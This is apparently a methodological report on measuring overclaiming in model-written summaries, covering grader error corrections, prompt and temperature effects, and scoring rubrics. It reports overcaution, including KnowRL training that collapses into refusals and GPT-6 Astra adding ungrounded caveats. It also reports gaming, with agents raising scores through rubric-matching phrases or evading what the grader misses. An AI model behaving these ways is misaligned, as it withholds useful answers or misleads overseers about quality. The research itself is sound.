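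Zhang, Wang and Lei also calculate that if a gate has a flagged rate of 10% and a hit rate of about 20%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed false-alarm rate. They treat this as a rough illustration, partly because they measured the hit rate over recurring patterns of failure, not individual conversations. Using a hit rate measured on single claims to correct an overclaiming rate per summary would create the same mismatch.

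### Why confirmed flags are not enough

Having people check only the flagged claims saves effort, but it leaves out the overclaims that the grader missed. In the example, people would confirm 35 of every 40 flags for System A (88%) and 20 of every 25 for System B (80%). Multiplying the flagged rates by these shares gives only the rates of overclaims that the grader caught, 35% and 20%. Missed overclaims make up another 15% of System A's claims and 30% of System B's. The 62% confirmation figure for SmoothScore has the same limitation.

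The confirmed share also changes with the true rate. With System A's hit and false-alarm rates, people would confirm 88% of flags if half of the claims were overclaims, but only 44% if a tenth were. The confirmed share therefore depends on how the sample is chosen. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic grader that looked for unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For one prompt, a reference grader confirmed 67% of the flags in a sample weighted towards difficult cases and 96% in a balanced sample.

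The human-labelled sample therefore has to include unflagged claims. With both kinds, we can estimate the rate directly:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flagged claims that overclaim + unflagged rate × share of unflagged claims that overclaim

For System B, this is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

Sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged claims can distort the estimated hit and false-alarm rates. Suppose people label 100 of each from System B and find 80 overclaims among the flagged claims and 40 among the unflagged. The hit rate seems to be 80 ÷ 120, or 67%, and the false-alarm rate 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The false-alarm rate then equals System B's flagged rate, so the correction gives an overclaiming rate of zero.

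The error arises because unflagged claims are three times as common as flagged ones in System B's output but equally common in the sample. Counting each unflagged claim three times fixes this. The hit rate becomes 80 ÷ (80 + 120), or 40%, and the false-alarm rate becomes 20 ÷ (20 + 180), or 10%.

### Sampling by system and type of overclaim

People should label a separate random sample from each system, without knowing which system wrote a claim or whether the grader flagged it. They should also record whether each overclaim concerns scope or strength, because the grader's hit rate on a system depends on that system's mix of errors. Suppose the grader catches 70% of overclaims that widen scope and 40% of those that inflate strength. If 80% of System A's overclaims widened scope and 20% inflated strength, the grader's hit rate on System A would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. If a new version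 of System A fixed only the scope errors, the hit rate would need to be estimated again, even with the same grader.

The flags can't show the true mix of overclaim types, because the grader catches a larger share of scope overclaims than of other types. In this case, 88% of the overclaims it caught would concern scope, compared with 80% of all overclaims.

Nobody knows a claim's type before labelling it, so sampling by type has to rely on rough signs. For example, we could sample separately from summaries that have fewer hedges than their sources, then weight the results as before. Planted edits can supply examples of rare types, but natural errors may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones.

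### How many labels to collect

Lee and colleagues give the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If *F* is the flagged rate among *N* graded claims, *r* the true rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the standard error is approximately:

√[ *F*(1 − *F*)/*N* + (1 − *r*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *r*² *h*(1 − *h*)/*n*₁ ] ÷ (*h* − *f*)

Here *n*₁ is the number of labelled claims that overclaim and *n*₀ is the number that do not. Grading more claims shrinks only the first term, so a small labelled sample still limits the precision of the estimate.

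An alternative is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. A tuned version, PPI++, estimates the true rate as:

overclaiming rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate among the other claims − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

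The weight λ is larger when the grader is more informative. Suppose 54% of the claims in a labelled sample from System B are overclaims, and the grader flags 29% of the claims in that sample but only 25% of the claims outside it. The sample probably contains a higher share of overclaims than System B's output as a whole. The best λ for System B is 0.4 when there are many more graded claims than labels, so the estimate falls by 0.4 × 4 percentage points, from 54% to 52.4%.

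The table shows the margin of error that the published formulas give for the example. The margin is in percentage points on either side of 50%, and it assumes that the number of graded claims is very large and all claims are independent.

| Human labels per system | Rogan–Gladen, System A | Rogan–Gladen, System B | Labels alone, either system | PPI++, System A | PPI++, System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
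| 100 | ±12.7 | ±26.5 | ±9.8 | ±7.7 | ±9.2 |
| 200 | ±8.9 | ±18.8 | ±6.9 | ±5.5 | ±6.5 |
| 400 | ±6.3 | ±13.3 | ±4.9 | ±3.9 | ±4.6 |

With either system, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the grader and counting the overclaims in the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. PPI++ does better than labels alone, but the gain is small for System B because the grader misses most of that system's overclaims.

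The older Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the labels come from an earlier batch. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true rate has changed since people labelled the sample, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the hit and false-alarm rates are the same. For overclaiming, those rates usually stay the same only if the mix of scope and strength errors does too. If that is doubtful, labelling a new random sample from each system and using PPI++ is safer.

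A correction based on a small sample of labelled responses can be too imprecise to be useful. Crayton used 48 labelled responses per prompt to correct the estimated difference between two prompts, and got 3 points, with an interval from −15 to +20. Labelling 300 matched pairs of responses directly gave a difference of 7 points, with an interval from 2 to 12. Another language model supplied the reference labels in both cases, so neither figure establishes the true difference.

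### Claims from the same report

The margins in the table are too narrow if many claims come from the same report. Those claims share a source, a topic and a style, so if the grader misunderstands the source, it may misjudge several of them. A second claim from the same report therefore adds less information than a claim from a different report.

If each report contributes *k* claims and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. Suppose people label 400 claims, eight from each of 50 reports, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 2.4, so the sample is about as informative as 167 independent claims, and the margin of error is about 1.5 times as wide as it would be with 400 independent claims. Labelling two claims from each of 200 reports would reduce the factor to 1.2.

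*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much a grader's errors can cluster. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists, and 46 of its 85 errors came from three of the 13 questions. A standard way to allow for clustering is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result. It should draw whole reports, with all their claims, instead of individual claims. If several reports share sources, it should draw them as a group.

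### Reliability figures that describe the test set

A published reliability figure can't replace the grader's hit and false-alarm rates. Zhu built the science answers so that the correct marks were known, then calculated KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the grader's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, so treating it as the grader's reliability would make a perfect grader look equally poor.

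KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on that spread, even though the grader's error rate stayed at 4.7%. KR-20 for an overclaiming checklist could likewise be close to zero, even with perfect grading, if every summary in the test set were about equally faithful.

Two other statistics can be mistaken for measures of accuracy. The dependability index compares squared distances from a pass mark, and even the correct marks scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on it. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would get the same pass or fail result with a different sample of checklist items, and the correct marks scored 0.75 to 0.85. Zhu recommends also calculating all such statistics on the correct labels and reporting the grader's two error rates. None of the three statistics shows the bias of Claude Haiku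 4.5, which credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked but missed only 0.1% of those they contained.

Overall accuracy can hide similar differences in error rates between prompts. Crayton's grader had an F1 score of 0.916 across six prompts, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. The samples were too small to rule out equal rates, but in a separate matched sample, the difference between two prompts was 9 points by the grader's labels and 2 points by the reference labels.

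### One set of answers, two graders

Without a correction, changing the grader can change both the overclaiming rate and the ranking of systems. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models five three-part questions. Each question was paired in turn with six sets of reference material, five of which covered only some of the parts. Each model answered each of the 30 combinations five times. A grader checked whether the answer added an unsupported claim to any covered part, including by strengthening the material, for example by changing "may" to "will". Mohammadi then had a stronger model grade the same answers.

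| Model that wrote the answers | Added-claim rate with Claude Haiku 4.5 as grader | Added-claim rate with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 41% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama look equally good when Haiku grades both models' answers, but 15 points apart when Claude Sonnet 5.5 does. On the share of all parts handled correctly, Haiku led by 10 points when it was the grader, but there was no clear difference when Sonnet graded.

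The higher rates aren't necessarily more accurate. The 25% and 56% in the first row could both come from a true rate of 50% if the graders had hit rates of 40% and 90% and false-alarm rates of 10% and 22%. But a true rate of 20% would fit equally well with hit rates of 65% and 90% and false-alarm rates of 15% and 47.5%. Telling these cases apart requires labelled answers.

Mohammadi labeled some answers by hand, but too few to estimate these rates. In the last round, which used answers written under stricter instructions, his labels matched Claude Haiku 4.5's on 20 of 30 parts and Claude Sonnet 5.5's on 22. When he reread the disagreements, he decided he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases.

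Human labellers can also miss problems. In a study by Zhang, Wang and Lei, two people independently checked 80 conversations, and one found 15 defects while the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had overlooked a real defect. All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so at best they estimate the rate the same people would have found by labelling every claim.

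## Testing what raises or lowers overclaiming

A better prompt, a lower temperature or fuller sources might reduce overclaiming in model-written summaries. To test each change, researchers have to compare overclaiming rates with and without it while keeping everything else the same.

### Changing one thing at a time

To test whether asking for accuracy changes how a model summarizes trials, we can give the same version of the model the same 100 papers twice, once with a plain request and once with an added sentence about accuracy. The temperature and grader stay the same. A third prompt with an irrelevant extra sentence, for example about spelling, lets us check whether any added instruction has the same effect. We can also try several wordings of the accuracy request, because the result for one wording may not hold for others.

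Reusing the papers also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 40 summaries overclaim with the plain prompt and 50 with the accuracy prompt, a difference of 10 percentage points. With two different sets of papers, the margin of error would be about ±13.7 points. With the same papers, we can count the ones whose summaries switched. If *b* of *n* papers switched from a faithful summary to an overclaim and *c* switched the other way, the margin is approximately:

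1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] ÷ *n*

With 20 switches towards overclaiming and 10 away from it, the margin of error is ±10.6 points. The estimated increase is 10 points, so even then, 100 papers are slightly too few to rule out no effect.

A lower rate can also hide a loss of content, as in these invented results:

| Prompt | Claims | Overclaims | Overclaiming rate per claim | Sound claims |
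|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 180 | 30% | 420 |
| New prompt A | 600 | 90 | 15% | 510 |
| New prompt B | 300 | 45 | 15% | 255 |

Both new prompts halve the overclaiming rate, but prompt B also omits 165 sound claims. Readers can see this difference if the number of claims and words is published for each prompt. They can't tell from these counts whether a claim stayed in the summary but became vague, such as "drug X might have some effect", so the comparison also needs an underclaiming rate.

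### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee found that their step-by-step prompt, which included advice to take a deep breath, made no significant difference overall. With their accuracy prompt, which included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.90 times as high as with the plain request (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26).

Six models summarized the 100 medical abstracts with each of the three prompts. The table shows how many of their summaries were generalized. For comparison, 20 of the abstracts themselves were generalized.

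| Model | Plain | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Over these six models, the share of generalized summaries rose from 53% with the plain prompt to 64% with the accuracy prompt. That is about a fifth more, not twice as many, because 1.90 is a ratio of odds. DeepSeek accounts for 41 of the 71 additional generalized summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced seven fewer with the accuracy prompt, which may well be chance. The safest reading is that the accuracy instruction increased generalization a lot in one model and slightly in several others.

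More generalized summaries don't always mean more errors. For two older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also counted each kind of change across all 200 abstracts:

| Change from abstract to summary | GPT-3.5 Turbo: plain → accuracy | GPT-4 Turbo: plain → accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion broadened | 23 → 33 | 41 → 47 |
| Conclusion narrowed | 9 → 2 | 8 → 4 |
| Finding became a generic | 31 → 31 | 51 → 47 |
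| Finding became a recommendation | 3 → 7 | 5 → 10 |

The accuracy prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's count of generalized summaries by 17, but only 10 of these came from more broadening. The other seven came from less narrowing, which makes summaries more faithful. The total number of broadened and narrowed conclusions hardly changed, rising from 32 to 35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 49 to 51 for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence of harm is clearer for the newer models. With the prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 61 medical conclusions, up from 48, and DeepSeek broadened 67, up from 29. Neither had narrowed many conclusions without the prompt.

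Summary length could explain part of the increase, since a longer summary is more likely to contain a broad claim. The regression accounted for the model, the temperature and repeated tests, but not length.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may have caused something like the "ironic rebound" seen in people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they stress that this is untested. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides some related evidence from 40,000 responses to prompts that prohibited a particular word. Violations were more common when the word would have been likely without the prohibition. The fitted curve gives a violation rate of about 5% for a word that otherwise had almost no chance of appearing, and 45% for one that was nearly certain to.

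This shows that prohibitions often fail where they are most needed, but a rebound would require the prohibition to increase the behavior it forbids. Even with a 45% failure rate, the prohibition prevented most uses of a nearly certain word, whereas the accuracy prompt was followed by an increase in broad conclusions. The word "inaccuracies" is also vague. A model could easily follow the instruction for names and numbers and still change "lowered" to "lowers".

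### Lowering the temperature

The same study found a larger effect for temperature. At 0, the most predictable setting, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. A model that generalized in 50% of its summaries at 0.7 would do so in about 19% at 0, and a rate of 80% would fall to about 49%.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for high-stakes summaries. This is easy to try where the software allows it, though many chat websites don't. The reported effect is large, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 400 of the 4,300 summaries of abstracts used this setting, and apparently none came from the newer models, which ran at 0.7 or on chat websites. The paper's tables also omit the counts at temperature 0, so readers can't check whether the effect was similar for each model.

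It isn't obvious why a lower temperature should help. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, which makes its output more uniform. If that word is "lowers", the model will overclaim every time.

### The untested split between scope and strength

Chen and colleagues propose another explanation for the accuracy result in their August 2026 preprint. They argue that asking a model to be accurate also pressures it to sound certain. The model would then narrow the scope of its claims but remove hedges and conditions, because those read as uncertainty. A single measure of overclaiming would mix the two effects.

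The preprint's abstract and conclusion report as a finding that accuracy prompts move the two dimensions in opposite directions, but the researchers had not yet run the experiment and have no evidence for this. In the section about the experiment, they wrote "Not measured here" and described the opposite directions as a registered prediction.

The explanation also fits the original result poorly. Peters and Chin-Yee counted present-tense claims as generalized even when they were hedged, so removing hedges could not have raised their totals. The increase for the two older models was in changes from past to present tense, and the number of these changes equals the number of broadened conclusions in the table. Chen and colleagues class this kind of change as a scope edit, but they predict that accuracy prompts reduce scope errors.

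They could reply that a change of tense should be grouped with strength. They mention an alternative grouping that separates explicit scope from markers of modality and degree, and it fits their graders' results slightly better than the original. Under that grouping, the flat numbers for generics and the rising numbers for tense would look more like their prediction. But they would be redefining the categories after seeing the data and relying on small changes in two old models.

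A proper test would use both prompts on the same papers and have people mark scope and strength errors separately. The researchers have stated in advance that their explanation fails if both kinds of error move in the same direction. Raw flags from a model grader would probably understate any rise in strength errors, since the seven graders in their main experiment detected fewer strength edits than scope edits.

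### Full documents and calibration instructions

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on 61 ResearcherBench questions under four conditions. The models either searched the web, as they had for their original reports, or received the full text of the documents those reports had cited, with web search turned off. In each case, they worked with or without calibration instructions, such as to state the conditions behind each result and to mention disagreements. SmoothScore was then used to score all the reports.

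| What the agent had | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Luna: report length, number of conclusions | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: report length, number of conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 1.0×, 416 | 61% | 1.0×, 407 |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 1.0×, 397 | 44% | 1.1×, 391 |
| Full documents | 23% | 1.6×, 390 | 51% | 1.2×, 394 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 1.4×, 378 | 25% | 1.3×, 367 |

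Documents and instructions together reduced overclaiming by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, the separate reductions add up to about 10 percentage points, but the combined reduction was 17. For Sonnet 5, they add up to 27 points, and the combined reduction was 36. The average scores show the same pattern. If we treat the four sets of reports as independent, the extra improvement is about 2 standard errors for Luna and 2.7 for Sonnet 5, based on the published intervals, so it is probably real.

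The researchers interpret the results to mean that instructions help most when the agent has the evidence it needs to follow them. This makes sense, because an agent can't state a trial's conditions if it has seen only a sentence about the result.

The reports improved under the combined condition even though they became 30% to 40% longer. The number of conclusions fell by about 10%, but the number scoring 1 or 2 rose from about 294 to 332 for Luna and from 159 to 275 for Sonnet 5.

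Individual conclusions may still have lost content. One question was how a model can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks. The original report recommended protection that was "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", and GPT-5 scored this 4 because the evidence also supported freezing. The new report recommended protecting useful parameters and listed both frozen and soft methods, which scored 1. The paper presents this as the same takeaway, but only the original chose between the methods. The change is right if the evidence favours neither, although a reader who has to pick a method learns less from the new version.

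The document condition gave agents the full texts, but it also removed search, and the prompt restricted agents to the supplied documents. A model that can't use what it remembers from training has fewer chances to make claims the documents don't support. Separating these effects would take another condition in which agents had the full texts without that restriction.

### How rarely agents open what they cite

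Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. It opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited on ResearcherBench (19%), and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). A snippet can easily contain a study's main result but leave out its limits, which may be one reason the full texts helped.

However, the two percentages aren't comparable, because Sonnet 5's figure counts only successful requests for a full page. Its search tool also returns page content, but in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't see how much text the model had already received from the search.

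Opening more pages doesn't reliably go with better reports either. On the same questions, QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited, yet 55% of its conclusions scored 3 or more. GPT-5.6 Sol opened 28%, and 27% of its conclusions scored that high. QUEST's rate is probably high because another model reads each page for it and returns only extracts that suit QUEST's stated goal. If the goal is to find support for a method, the extracts may well omit the method's failures. Sonnet 5's rate remained at 51% even when it had every document in full, so lack of access can't be its main problem.

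### When the prompt resembles the rubric

The calibration instructions closely match the faults that SmoothScore looks for:

| Instruction to the agent | Fault that SmoothScore penalizes |
|---|---|
| State the conditions of each result and don't generalize beyond them | Scope expansion |
| Point out where the documents disagree | Hidden disagreement |
| Don't combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion | Unsupported composition |
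| Avoid conclusive language unless the documents clearly warrant it | Premature closure |

The lists naturally overlap because they describe the same goal, but this lets an agent improve its score by adding phrases the grader rewards, even if its conclusion stays nearly the same. Instructions like these can also lead to needless qualification, which SmoothScore barely penalizes.

One of the paper's examples suggests that this happened. The question was how hospitals could use two machine-learning techniques to overcome technical and legal barriers. Luna originally called a layered combination of methods "the most credible approach", and GPT-5 scored this answer 3. With the full documents, Luna called a similar combination "the strongest approach" and again got a 3. When it also had the instructions, Luna kept that phrase and the same list, but added that the combination could substantially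 lower the risks, but that the documents did not support claiming that it eliminates them. GPT-5 scored this version 1.

The added sentence is useful because the question asked about overcoming the barriers. But "strongest" still implies a comparison with other approaches, which the new caveat doesn't address. A two-point improvement therefore seems generous.

A fairer test would have people who haven't read the instructions judge reports from all four conditions without knowing which is which. Their labels would also show whether GPT-5 is more likely to miss an overclaim when it comes with a caveat. If so, part of the fall from 61% to 25% is due to GPT-5 catching a smaller share of the overclaims.

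Another safeguard is to use a measure with different criteria. The researchers did this in a separate experiment on revising reports, which they scored with ResearcherBench's expert-written rubrics. Revision with the full documents raised Luna's score by 4.1 points and Sonnet 5's by 9.7, so the documents probably do improve the content. The paper reports no such check for the calibration instructions.

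### Questions that ask for a winner

The wording of a question can also encourage an overclaim. Suppose someone asks an agent, "Which is better for older patients, drug X or drug Y, and why?" The agent has to choose one to give a direct answer, and the "why" encourages it to collect arguments for that choice. If the person instead asks, "What do the trials show about drugs X and Y in older patients, and do they favour either?", the agent can directly answer that they favour neither.

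*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* identifies comparative questions and requests for an overview as particular risks for overclaiming. Asked to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, Sonnet 5 concluded that reinforcement learning generalizes while fine-tuning "tends to memorize training data". The evidence included cases where fine-tuning generalized well, and the claim scored 4. In an overview, an agent may instead merge several results into one statement or apply one result to the whole field. When asked about the sunflower conjecture, a problem in mathematics, DR Tulu wrongly credited "sunflower arguments" with a result.

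These are observations, and the paper gives no rates by type of question. Comparative questions may also cover subjects with more mixed evidence. In a controlled test, researchers would write each question in both forms, supply the same documents, and compare the answers.

The grader, GPT-5, receives the question along with each claim, so changing the question also changes the grader's input, even when the claim is identical. Giving the grader the same neutral question in both conditions would prevent this.

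Part of any remaining difference would come from the kind of claim each question produces. Under SmoothScore's rules, a promising rival doesn't count against "drug X is promising", but an equally good one does count against "drug X is the best option". Comparative questions produce more claims of the second type, so more of their claims can fail. The score correctly reflects this effect of asking for a winner.

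### Training models to overclaim less

Training could change a model's default behaviour, whereas prompts have to be repeated with every request. But it is hard to find a training signal that rewards faithful claims and that the model can't satisfy in some easier way.

One common method, preference training, uses pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. In TriDeHall-ECP, a 2026 corpus of such pairs about the scope of scientific claims, Chen and colleagues could identify nearly every preferred text from surface features alone. A model trained on these pairs could therefore learn to imitate the preferred length and style without learning to match claims to evidence.

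Using a model grader as the training signal has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may exploit whatever its grader can't distinguish. Their seven graders detected strengthened quantifiers about twice as often as removed hedges, so a model penalized for each flag might learn to stop strengthening quantifiers but keep removing hedges such as "may". The flagged rate would then fall by more than the true overclaiming rate.

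Training models on general research tasks doesn't seem to be enough to prevent overclaiming. DR Tulu and QUEST were both trained with reinforcement learning to write research reports, yet on every dataset, more than half of their conclusions scored 3 or more. The researchers did not score the same models before this training, so the results don't show whether it reduced overclaiming.

Chen and colleagues also cite work that trained conversational agents to express no more confidence than their competence justified, and work that adjusted expressed uncertainty by changing a model's internal activations. Both methods address a model's confidence in its own answers rather than the uncertainty in a source, so they may not work for summaries.

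To test a training method for summaries, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same papers, one with summaries checked for scope and strength and the other with unchecked summaries of similar length. They should then give both copies the same plain prompt and papers from fields absent from the training data, and score the resulting summaries with human labels or a grader not used in training.

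## Grading arguments on separate axes and guarding against needless caution

People who train models or choose between answers usually want a single quality score. One score can hide an overclaim in an argument, because the argument can cite its sources accurately, answer the question directly and still conclude more than the evidence supports.

### Three scores for one argument

Suppose someone asks, "Should doctors try drug X first in older adults with mild hypertension?" A model has the three trials of drug X and answers:

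"Yes. Over 12 weeks, drug X lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than a placebo in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension (trial 1). A second trial found a similar fall in the same age group (trial 2). Drug X is therefore the best first treatment for high blood pressure."

Both citations are accurate, and the answer is clear. But no trial compared drug X with another drug, and the conclusion covers patients of every age. This rubric scores the three properties separately, with more points for better answers:

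| Axis | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | Every cited source supports its sentence | A source supports only part of its sentence | A source does not support its sentence |
| Evasion | Answers the question, or explains why the evidence can't settle it | Answers an easier question | Takes no position and gives no reason |
| Overclaiming | The conclusion is no broader or firmer than the evidence | The conclusion needs a caveat or narrower wording | The conclusion needs replacing |

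Here are the scores for the first answer and two alternatives:

| Answer | Citation accuracy | Evasion | Overclaiming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes… the best first treatment for high blood pressure." | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "Treatment depends on many factors. One trial tested drug X in older adults (trial 1). Patients should ask their doctor." | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| "The trials can't settle this. Drug X lowered blood pressure more than a placebo in older adults (trial 1), but no trial compared it with another drug." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

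The first two answers have the same total score but need opposite corrections. The third shows why declining to pick a side isn't always evasive. A grader that penalized every answer without a "yes" or "no" would push models towards overclaiming.

The citation score covers one sentence at a time, while the overclaiming score compares the conclusion with all the trials. Graders often miss that a hedge has been removed, so asking about scope and certainty in separate questions is safer.

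### *PRISM*'s two labels and one score

*PRISM* compares five automated reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 machine-learning papers. It gives each novelty claim in a review two separate labels, one for whether the claim is supported and one for whether it is overstated or understated. A model grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assigns both labels after comparing the claim with related papers. If a reviewer calls a method identical to earlier work but the grader finds only a similar method, the grader labels the claim partially supported and overstated.

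The main results then combine these judgments into one scale, which the researchers convert to a score from 0 to 1:

| Verdict | Points | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | +2 | 1.00 |
| Overstated | +1 | 0.75 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0.50 |
| Understated | −1 | 0.25 |
| Unsupported | −2 | 0.00 |

The scale ranks overstated claims above vague ones, and vague claims above understated ones. This makes some sense for novelty, because "understated" means the reviewer missed closely related work. Applied to summaries, the same scale would reward exaggeration over caution.

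Reviewers can also raise the score by choosing easy claims. The SEA system had the highest average, 0.85, compared with 0.80 for human reviewers. It called the work novel in 83% of its claims, compared with 62% for people. Such praise is easier to support than criticism, which has to point to a specific earlier paper. SEA also made only 2.9 novelty claims per review, while another system, DeepReview, made 7.5. On *PRISM*'s separate score for finding flaws, SEA did worse than human reviewers, finding only 20% of the critical flaws compared with their 31%.

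The novelty verdicts are also fairly noisy. When experts scored a sample of the claims, their agreement with the grader had a kappa of only 0.33.

### One-sided and overconfident answers

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) measures balance and confidence separately. The study gave public search and research systems 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5 split each answer into statements, labelled each statement as for, against or neutral towards the view implied by the question, and rated the confidence of the whole answer from 1 to 5.

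An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. A one-sided answer is overconfident if it has a confidence rating of 5. The table shows the rates of both kinds of answer for six systems in August 2025, and the share of citations whose source supported the statement.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% |
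| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 31.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 62.1% |

Copilot gave one-sided answers to nearly every question but never sounded strongly confident, so checking tone alone would have missed the imbalance. GPT-5 deep research had the most accurate citations, yet over half of its answers were one-sided. It also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, which suggests it followed the view implied by the wording.

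Under these definitions, an answer with no arguments on either side counts as one-sided, so the evasive answer about drug X might fail along with the exaggerated one. This may affect Copilot's figure, since only 13% of its statements were relevant to the question. An answer with forty arguments for a view and one against it still counts as balanced. GPT-5 deep research averaged 142 statements per answer, which gave it many chances to include an opposing point.

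Neither measure compares the conclusion with the evidence. A firm, one-sided answer to the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer would be right. An answer that mentions one objection before reaching an extreme conclusion can't count as overconfident under this definition. One-sidedness is a useful warning sign on contested questions, but it can't replace an overclaiming score.

The grader's confidence ratings matched human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 on 100 answers. The correlation was 0.62 for ratings of whether a source supported a statement.

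### What a penalty on overclaiming alone invites

Suppose a developer scores summaries of the first drug X trial only for overclaiming. Three of these four sentences get full marks:

| Summary | Overclaims? |
|---|---|
| Drug X lowers blood pressure in patients with hypertension. | Yes |
| Over 12 weeks, drug X may lower systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | No |
| Drug X might have some effect on blood pressure in some patients. | No |
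| Researchers tested drug X for 12 weeks in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | No |

Only the second is a good summary. The third is so hedged that the finding is no longer clear, and the fourth leaves the finding out. Both are easy for a model to write because neither requires judging how strong the evidence is.

Training for factual accuracy has produced a similar kind of silence. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods. One of them, KnowRL, rewards a model with 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for declining to answer, and takes away 1 point for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, this part of the reward for answering is on average:

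2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

Answering earns more than 1 point on average only if *p*, the chance of being right, is above two-thirds, so a model that is 60% sure does better by declining. In the reproduction, every run with the published learning rate ended in refusals, as did every run without an initial stage of supervised training. The released version of the model avoided this collapse in training, but it still declined most questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Its reported score went up anyway because the score leaves out declined questions.

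### How GPT-6 Astra revises authors' claims

Excessive hedging is harder to count than silence because a hedge may be justified. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026) measures hedging in revised research papers. The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release and asked 12 models to revise each paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review". Eight were GPT versions, and the other four were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7.

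A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the revisions with the original paragraphs. It counted three kinds of sentence as ungrounded qualifications:

- statements that the results do not show something, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that…"
- doubts or limitations that are missing from the original
- restrictions to "the evaluated settings" that don't name the settings

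The rate is the number of these sentences per 100 words. The same model also tracked the authors' 482 claims. It counted a claim as softened if the revision weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision denied that the authors' version was true or had been shown.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
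| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added roughly one ungrounded qualification per paragraph. It also retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results.

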